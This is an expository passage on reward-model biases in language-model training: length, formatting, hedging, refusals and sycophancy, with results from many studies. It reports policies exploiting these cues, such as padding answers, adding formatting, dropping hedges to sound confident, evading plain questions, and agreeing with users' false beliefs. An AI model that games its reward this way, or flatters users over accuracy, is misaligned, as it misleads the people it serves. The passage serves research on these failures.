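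How much of a policy's improvement can be attributed to length alone also depends on the measure used. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The largest model's answers grew from an average of 184 words to 267. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose by 8.3 points, or by 7.0 points when GPT-4's answers had matching lengths. Across three model sizes, between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after length matching.

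In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, only 2% to 53% of the gain in reward was independent of length. The two studies differed in their training methods and also in what they measured. Singhal and colleagues used the reward model's score, while Hu and colleagues counted a judge's choices. A policy can earn most of its extra reward through length and still improve in ways that a judge notices.

### Newer reward models that penalise long answers

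More recent reward models no longer all respond to length in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was short or long.

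None of the five did. The oldest, a DeBERTa model that OpenAssistant released in 2023, was no better than chance at telling the short correct solutions from the incorrect ones. It picked the correct solution far more often in its long form, presumably because it favoured length.

Several of the newer models showed the opposite pattern and picked the correct solution less often when it was long. In some cases they scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

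A reward model can reasonably penalize a 477-word solution to a simple problem, but scoring it below a wrong answer is a mistake. Some of the penalty may still be deserved, because a small model can introduce errors when it expands a correct solution.

The penalty isn't general either, since the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B still rises with length on the answers in RewardBench 2, which cover many subjects. The rank correlation is 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they partly reflect that some prompts call for longer answers. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across the five reward models was only 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on the mathematics problems. The reward models of 2023 had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 on a similar measure.

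Reward models trained on human choices will therefore not always learn to reward length. A feature's usefulness depends on the data distribution, which developers change when they choose different pairs. Under the hypothesis, a reward model will respond to whatever cues its own data contain, so we can't predict whether it will reward length without examining those data.

The same reward model can favour longer answers to general questions and penalise them in mathematics, so a single weight for length is too simple a description. A cue whose direction changes between subjects can look almost useless overall and still be exploitable within each subject.

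The source of the penalty is unclear. If shorter solutions win more often in the curated mathematics data, brevity is a predictive cue there, and a policy can exploit it by leaving out steps. If they don't, the penalty arose during training and not from a pattern in the data. Counting how often the shorter solution wins would help settle this. Fein and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so they could not show whether the penalty leads to answers that are too short.

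### Formatting in human votes

Votes in Chatbot Arena favour formatted answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting in about 50,000 of its comparisons. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%, respectively. These counts don't show whether voters preferred the lists themselves or the models that write them.

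LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) offers a way to separate the two. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has a strength. It added terms for the style of the two answers, so that the chance of the first answer winning becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where the β are the strengths of the two models and each z is a style difference. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, and then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens thus counts for much more between short answers than between long ones.

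The coefficient for length was 0.249. When two models are equally strong, a one-unit increase in z for length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists arose because answers with lists tend to be long.

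These effects are small compared with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown in the same arena. Both analyses held length constant, but LMSYS's regression also adjusts for each model's overall strength, which may be higher among models that use a lot of Markdown. The analyses also define formatting differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with substantive quality. If voters choose longer answers because they explain more, the adjustment removes part of a real difference in quality.

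Arena, as the platform is now known, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform began in May 2026 to correct some of its votes for two more influences. Voters favoured the answer on the left of the screen and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. No policy can exploit its position on the screen, but the correction shows that votes depend on more than the answers.

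When researchers isolate structure, people's preference for it looks much stronger than in these votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models also agreed with people most on this cue, but much of that agreement arises because both chose the structured version about 90% of the time. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on about 18% of pairs, compared with the 12.6% observed. The result shows that the reward models learned that people generally prefer structure, but it is weaker evidence that they can tell when a list helps.

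### Formatting in reward models

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in one formatting pattern, such as bold type. They made 200 pairs for each pattern by removing it from answers that contained it. For the reward model FsfairX, they could also count how often the same patterns appeared in its 700,000 training pairs.

| Pattern | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Version with the pattern scored higher |
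|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favoured the four patterns that were more common in preferred answers and disfavoured the two that were less common. The order of the six patterns is also nearly the same in the model's preferences as in the data. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model learns its stylistic preferences from its data, including a bias against emoji that a developer might not have expected.

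The sizes of the reward model's preferences are harder to explain. Bold type and lists were both about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, yet the model almost always favoured bold type and favoured lists only two-thirds of the time. As with skew, the percentages do not show which pattern earned more points.

A second model, Zephyr, fits the explanation less well. It was trained by direct preference optimization on the UltraFeedback dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that exclamation marks were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers (22.5% against 24.0%), yet Zephyr scored the versions with exclamation marks higher 72% of the time. Bold type was slightly more common in preferred answers, but Zephyr scored the versions with bold type higher only 37.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its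 training data. Zephyr has no separate reward model. Its score is the change that training made to an answer's probability, which may respond to formatting differently from a reward model's score.

ArmoRM labelled most of the training pairs for the Skywork reward models. In the same test, it scored versions with lists higher only 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, but scored versions with bold type higher 98% of the time. The Skywork models' preference for structure therefore probably did not come from a direct preference for lists in ArmoRM. It may have come from bold type in structured answers, from the other datasets in the collection, or from better answers that happened to contain lists.

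Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can create such a preference. They removed every answer with lists from a set of training pairs and trained a reward model on the rest, which favoured lists 51.0% of the time. Then they added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The reward model favoured lists 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.70%. For bold type, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61.0% at the smaller share and 88.0% at the larger.

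Under the definition for pairs, a cue that appears in 0.14% of pairs, always on the preferred side, has a usefulness of the square root of 0.0014, or about 0.04. A cue can be almost useless on average and still have a large influence on the reward, because no other training pair provides evidence about it. The lack of counterexamples is also the main limit of the experiment, since formatted answers sometimes lose in ordinary preference data, and those losses would weaken the preference. The added pairs always favoured formatting, so a strong preference was the correct thing to learn from them.

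### When style favours the worse answer

A preference for formatting does the most harm when it outweighs a difference in correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a good answer and a bad one. In chat, for example, the bad answer contains factual errors. GPT-4o produced three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed in Markdown.

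Each good version is compared with each bad version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy is measured on the comparisons where the good answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy on those where the styles are equal, and "hard" accuracy on those where the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
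| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, its accuracy was slightly below chance, so an elaborate style raised its scores about as much as correctness did. SOLAR did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate, so even in 2024 not all reward models favoured elaborate answers.

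In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19, so the longer, wrong sentence scored higher than the correct one.

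The Skywork model's hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where errors are difficult to spot. We would expect this from the example of substance and padding, because the best score gives less weight to an answer's content and more to its length when the measure of content is noisier. A reward model that was better at checking proofs and programs would gain less from relying on their appearance.

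The benchmark does not completely isolate style. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so they also contain less information. In chat, the correct concise answers average 40 tokens and the incorrect Markdown answers average 489. A long answer with one false statement may contain more true information than a single correct sentence. Correctness is still the right standard for a factual question, but the hard comparisons do not separate a preference for formatting from a preference for information.

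Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), but the 46.6% should not be taken as the current state of the art. DynaCF reached 73.1% overall in 2026, compared with the Skywork model's average of 70.1% in 2024, though one cannot tell from an overall score how much of the improvement came from the hard comparisons. The newer Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested come from a later training pipeline, and their main length problem on mathematics may now be the opposite.

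### Policies that add formatting

Zhang and colleagues checked whether policies pick up the formatting that their reward models favour. They used four reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these pairs. Bold type and lists became more common with all four reward models. Bold type increased more when the reward model's training data included extra pairs favouring it.

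One of the four was trained without any formatted answers and showed almost no preference for lists in isolated pairs. Lists still became more common, probably because they accompanied something else that scored well.

Methods that repeatedly score the policy's newest answers increased formatting further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, one such method had produced about as much formatting as ordinary training did in a single round on 60,000, and it kept adding more.

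Liu and colleagues found that, across four policies from the TÜLU 2.5 family, the higher a reward model's hard accuracy in chat, the less its policy depended on length and Markdown for its win rate. Four policies are too few to establish a trend, but the result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

### Placing the two cues among the four cases

As long as extra text adds information the reader wants, length is part of real quality, and a reward model that ignored it would be worse. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far in treating length as an attribute with no causal influence on the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues are more careful, noting that length can reflect several mechanisms at once.

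When extra length adds no useful information, it is mainly a proxy cue. GPT-4 marked down repeated text, and people usually preferred the shorter of two rewritten answers, so new labels on a policy's padded answers should correct the reward model. But some annotators may like length for its own sake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and they sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. The penalty for long mathematical solutions reflects a proxy cue if brevity predicts the labels in the curated data. Otherwise, it looks more like model error.

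People's choices between the isolated pairs suggest that formatting is closer to a cue that raters favour. Some of its appeal may still be real quality, because a list can make instructions easier to follow. To find out, researchers would need to measure how well readers understand and use each version, since asking which one they prefer only measures the preference again.

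## Hedging and expressed confidence

An answer can convey doubt or confidence in several ways, which discussions of reward models often conflate. A language model asked for the capital of Mauritania might hedge ("I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott") or attach a numerical confidence ("Nouakchott. Confidence: 4 out of 10"). It might also write in an assertive tone, which depends more on the whole answer's wording than on any one phrase. An answer can be vague without expressing doubt. For example, "Mauritania's capital is an important coastal city" is assertive but gives the user almost no information.

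Most of the evidence suggests that reward models disfavour hedging, although people sometimes assume they favour it because a cautious answer is hard to fault. That reasoning fits vagueness better. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models scored the vaguer of two answers higher in about 61% of pairs. They suggest that broad statements lose comparisons less often in the training data because they are harder to falsify.

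### What annotators do with hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I think", and phrases that strengthen one, such as "I'm certain". Weakening phrases appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Text with neither kind of phrase was preferred 9% more often than text with either kind. Annotators therefore seem to dislike expressions of uncertainty without liking expressions of certainty.

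Hedging predicts the labels very weakly in these data. Its usefulness is only about −0.02 if the two answers in a pair hedge independently, compared with 0.56 for length in the example of substance and padding. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, and the counts do not show why any answer won. Movva and colleagues found a larger penalty of 14 points in HH-RLHF, one of the same datasets, but it also covers deflecting the question, which is a worse fault than saying "perhaps".

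Zhou and colleagues also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI agent's answer to a hard trivia question or look it up. The participants saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time, whether it claimed to be certain or made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A policy can therefore sound confident just by leaving out hedges.

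Well-placed hedges help people. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong, and people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When hedges were placed according to the partner's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 landed on correct turns, and acceptance of the wrong turns fell by 15.8 points, which was not statistically significant. A well-placed hedge is therefore part of a response's substantive quality, but annotators slightly penalise it on average in their labels.

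### Errors behind an assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of whole answers by giving language models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked any factual errors, and the researchers then checked a sample themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
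|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so presumably many didn't check when an answer sounded confident.

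The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, and they knew what they were testing. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may explain their lower error rate. None of this explains why crowd workers missed so many more errors in the authoritative answers.

A separate group rated overall quality, scoring the cautious answers worst and the authoritative ones slightly above those written without an instruction. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

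### Numerical confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stating a confidence score in an answer changes how reward models rate it. They took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and made two versions of each by adding a line with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave low confidence scores to the better answers and high ones to the worse answers, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often.

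The hypothesis does not easily explain this result. Leng and colleagues note that the datasets used for reward models generally contain no stated confidence scores, and a cue that never appears in the data cannot help predict preferences there. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps from verbal hedges or from what the underlying language model had already learned about ratings. The reward models' preference weakened but did not disappear when Leng and colleagues removed the prompt that asked for a confidence score and explained the scale. This suggests they respond partly to what the number means and not just to the digit.

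The effect on policies depended on whether they wrote confidence scores during training. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They say that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, but when Llama 3 8B answered without written reasoning, this training reduced the error on four of six test sets. They then kept the same reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, and training increased the error on five of the six. The policy could exploit the reward model's preference for high scores only if it had the chance to write scores during training. Confidence can also rise when developers penalise a different cue, as Lamparth and colleagues found with length.

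### Five reward models and the hedged answer

Fein and colleagues set out how a good reward model should treat hedging. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. On tasks the reward model is able to judge, its scores should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should score a correct answer lower when it is hedged, but still above any wrong answer. It should also score a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one. Researchers tested this on four sets of questions by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In a second test, they attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer, noted which label the reward model scored highest, and correlated that label with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first.

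| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above direct wrong answer (range over four question sets) | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Correlation of preferred confidence label with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 points | 0.00 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 points | 0.07 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 points | 0.18 |
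| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 points | 0.27 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 points | 0.35 |

The five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones in 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the hedged correct answer lost to the direct wrong answer more often than it won, so adding one cautious phrase often lowered the score more than being wrong did.

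The Skywork Llama model had one of the largest penalties for hedging but was also the best at matching a confidence label to correctness, so results for one way of expressing confidence don't carry over to another. Fein and colleagues used a single hedging phrase, and a milder one might draw a smaller penalty.

A score that adds a fixed amount for each cue, like the one in the example of substance and padding, cannot follow the ordering, because hedging would have to lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Most of the reward models did not do this. On mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model always preferred the direct version of the correct answer, whether or not it had ranked that answer first. The AllenAI model came closer on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first and only 23.5% of the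 time when it hadn't, so a reward model can learn to treat hedging this way.

The DeBERTa model can also be roughly compared with its training data, because it was trained on Zhou and colleagues' four datasets. They used the model to score openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings implies a 99.7% chance that an annotator prefers the plain one. The annotators' actual preference of 9% corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2 points.

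Unfinished sentences are unlike anything in the training data, which may be why this looks like enormous exaggeration. On Fein and colleagues' complete answers, the same model preferred the direct wrong answer only 61% to 73% of the time. These percentages, like skew, ignore the size of each lead, so they are not evidence that the model exaggerated what it learned.

### Proxy cue or rater-favoured cue

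Language models hedge more when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

Even perfect annotators, who cared only about correctness, would teach a reward model to penalise hedging, which would make confidence a proxy cue. If one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random from that study and only one contains a hedge, the unhedged answer is the right one 72% of the time. A reward model trained on these annotators' choices, with no other evidence, should then score the hedged answer about one point lower. The signal is weak overall, however, because most answers contain no hedge. As a test for wrong answers, hedging scored 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5.

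The correlation between expressed confidence and correctness is also easy to reverse. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. Hosking and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction that made the confident answers wrong more often than the hedged ones. In this hypothesis, a non-robust feature is a useful one whose correlation with correctness can be reversed this easily without improving the answers.

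If assertiveness were a pure proxy cue, new labels on the altered answers would correct the reward model. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that they wouldn't, since raters scored the authoritative answers at least as highly as the ordinary ones. By that test, assertiveness is a rater-favoured cue. But the raters may have taken assertiveness as evidence of accuracy and not checked, rather than liking it for its own sake, like the annotators in the earlier example who never look up an invented citation. If so, assertiveness would become a proxy cue once the raters could see which answers were wrong.

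An experiment could test whether annotators dislike hedging itself or take it as a sign that an answer is less accurate. Annotators would compare a hedged and a direct version of the same answer, and half of them would also see the verified answer. If those who know that an answer is wrong still choose the direct version, they dislike hedging itself. If they switch to the hedged version, annotators normally use tone to guess accuracy, and labels from better-informed annotators would fix the reward model. Hosking and colleagues came close to running this experiment, but their answers differed in content as well as tone.

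A policy can gain only so much reward by removing hedges, because eventually none are left, whereas it can always make an answer longer. Zhou and colleagues found that only 5% of answers to ordinary prompts contained any phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty. The harm is mainly that readers aren't warned when an answer may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

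The limit may also explain an odd result in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models before and after RLHF. The base models used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, and the RLHF models did the opposite, although neither the annotators nor the reward model preferred strengthening phrases to plain text. Many of the prompts included an explicit request for a level of certainty, which discouraged plain statements. A policy that had learned to avoid hedges would then have been left mostly with strengthening phrases.

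### Refusals and excessive caution

Raters usually punish refusals even more than hedges. Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to overall quality scores and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other type of error, and much more than a factual mistake. Movva and colleagues similarly found a 31-point penalty for refusals in Chatbot Arena. A policy optimized against a reward model trained on such labels will learn to guess instead of refusing.

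Preference data about safety can favour caution instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, applied a rule to WildGuardMix that favours refusing harmful requests, and a reward model may learn to favour refusing harmless ones too. In a possible example from Hosking and colleagues, Llama 2 advised against making sloe gin at home, while a model without RLHF gave a recipe. This is weak evidence about Llama 2's reward model, because only Llama 2 had a system message telling it to avoid harmful content.

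Wang and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence that the direction can reverse. Policies trained against their Llama proxy learned not to answer plain factual questions, so some reward models evidently reward evasion.

Developers can also make caution pay by design. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A policy that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it does better to abstain when

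$$p < \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 99% when λ = 100. When λ = 0, a wrong answer has no penalty, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. A reward model that scores refusals below wrong answers encourages guessing even more.

Written rubrics can have a similar effect when a language model does the labelling. An honesty rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives confident, entirely wrong answers the lowest of five scores. Unconfident wrong answers score one level higher, and "I don't know" scores one level above that. Preference pairs built from these scores would favour hedged wrong answers over confident ones, as Fein and colleagues' ordering requires, if the labelling model can identify wrong answers.

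Punishing false claims creates new ways to exploit a reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to describe images, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge instead of a reward model trained on preferences. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, the policy quickly made fewer false claims, but only by writing much shorter descriptions that left out more of the important facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* also expected hedging to become a problem, since "possibly" or "A or B" makes a claim harder to mark as false. It therefore told the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image was clear, and reduced the reward for every ambiguous phrase beyond a small allowance.

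## Sycophancy

An answer is sycophantic if it agrees with the user or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. A language model may endorse a false claim, for example that Nice is the capital of France. It may validate the user's conduct, as GPT-4o did when it told someone who had left their rubbish on a tree branch in a park that their intention to clean up was commendable. It may also overpraise the user's work.

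A model prone to one form of sycophancy is not always prone to the others. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared eight models on requests for personal advice. Gemini 1.5 Flash flattered and deferred to users least, and GPT-4o was among the worst. An earlier benchmark, which tested whether models stick to the facts when a user disputes them, had ranked the two in the opposite order.

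Agreement also differs from length and formatting because nobody can measure it from the answer alone. The same sentence can agree with one user and contradict another, and agreeing is a mistake only when the user is wrong.

### What annotators reward

The best-known evidence on the labels comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. Each comparison became a number φ, equal to +1, 0 or −1, and a regression estimated weights α that best predicted the annotators' choices:

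$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single property changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

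Optimisation can enlarge even this six-point effect, as it does the 53% preference discussed earlier. A reward model that fitted a 56% preference exactly would score the agreeing answer about 0.24 points higher, and at β = 0.1, optimising for that reward would raise a policy's rate of agreement from 50% to 92%.

However, the regression doesn't show that annotators reward agreement with falsehoods. Users are often right, and many of their beliefs are matters of taste, so an answer that matches their beliefs may simply be a good answer.

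Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each one, a language model wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowd workers without internet access chose between them. They usually chose the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

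The test favoured the sycophantic answers. The researchers chose each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, but apparently did not select the corrections this way. The results therefore show how people respond to very persuasive falsehoods, which strong optimisation might produce, and probably overstate how often people would choose ordinary ones.

The preference labels are easier to interpret for emotional validation. Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and had GPT-4o mark each answer for several behaviours. The preferred answers offered significantly more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as suggestions instead of instructions. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in whether they accepted the user's framing or recommended coping with a situation over changing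 it.

Yet language models do both more often than people do. Averaged over the eight models, 90% of answers accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human answers, and 53% recommended only coping, compared with 17%. If these datasets are typical, neither behaviour is a useful feature in the sense defined earlier, so the hypothesis does not explain where they come from.

Two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) suggest that people like validation for its own sake. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either affirmed their conduct or didn't. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Compared with the other participants in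 each experiment, those who got sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer that they were right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These participants gave ratings instead of choosing between two answers, and they judged advice about themselves or about someone they imagined being. An annotator reading a stranger's problem may care less about how kind the answer is.

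There is less evidence on praise. Sharma and colleagues showed that five assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. But their regression did not include praise among its 23 properties, so it cannot show whether annotators reward it.

### How reward models treat the user's opinion

For 95% of the misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic trained partly on the same data, scored the sycophantic answer above a correction that gave no explanation. This is weak evidence that the reward model favors agreement, because the sycophantic answers were also detailed and persuasive. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

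Sharma and colleagues also prefixed the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this prefix, best-of-N sampling using the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. The model could evidently distinguish the answers better than its ordinary scores suggested, so at least some of its errors came from what it rewarded rather than from an inability to detect the difference.

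Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models. They added a user's suggested answer to each question and recorded how often the reward model favored it. Favoring the suggestion might be reasonable when a reward model can't identify the correct answer, so for each model they kept only the questions on which it had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
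|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

All five reward models often switched to a wrong answer on questions they had got right. Each had answered all its questions correctly without a suggestion, so a correct suggestion should have left its accuracy at 100%. The right-hand column shows that the smallest Skywork model fell to 84%, which means that merely adding a suggestion to the prompt changed some of its rankings, and part of its 43.1% may be due to the same instability. This does not explain the AllenAI model's result, because that model almost never rejected a correct suggestion but followed a wrong one more than half the time.

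The filter also leaves in questions that a reward model got right only by a small margin, and on those some deference to the user would still make sense. Suppose that users are right in 80% of their claims and that annotators always choose the correct answer. When only one of two answers agrees with the user, that answer then wins 80% of the time. A reward model that cannot check the claim should score the agreeing answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. If it has some independent evidence about the claim, it should still score the agreeing answer higher unless that evidence alone makes the claim more than 80% likely to be false.

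Agreement would then be a proxy cue, learned from annotators who never rewarded a falsehood. A policy could exploit it by agreeing whenever the reward model was uncertain. The results for Claude 2's reward model fit this account, since it chose the sycophantic answer most often for the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated plausible. Researchers could test the account on the newer reward models by checking whether wrong suggestions succeed mainly where the correct answer had scored only slightly higher than the wrong one.

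It would also help explain why Fein and colleagues could not remove reward models' response to agreement with the user. Their method averages a reward model's internal activations over texts with a cue and over texts without it, takes the difference between the two averages as a direction, and deletes the part of each new activation along that direction. This reduced the models' responses to length and hedging. For agreement, they could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for correct ones or doing other damage. They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals. If the reward model has learned to treat the user's view as evidence of correctness, deleting its response to agreement deletes that evidence too.

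### A positive weight without human raters

Human vanity can't fully explain why reward models favour sycophancy, because a language model's labels can favour it too. *From Constitutions to Control* used no human labels, yet the reward it fitted to a Gemma model's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, into 329 criteria. Each of three language models then scored candidate answers on 89 of those criteria and ranked the answers while following the constitution. A linear model estimated how much each criterion counted towards the ranking.

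One answer alone isn't enough to judge sycophancy, because agreement with the user may be sincere. The grader therefore compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance had changed.

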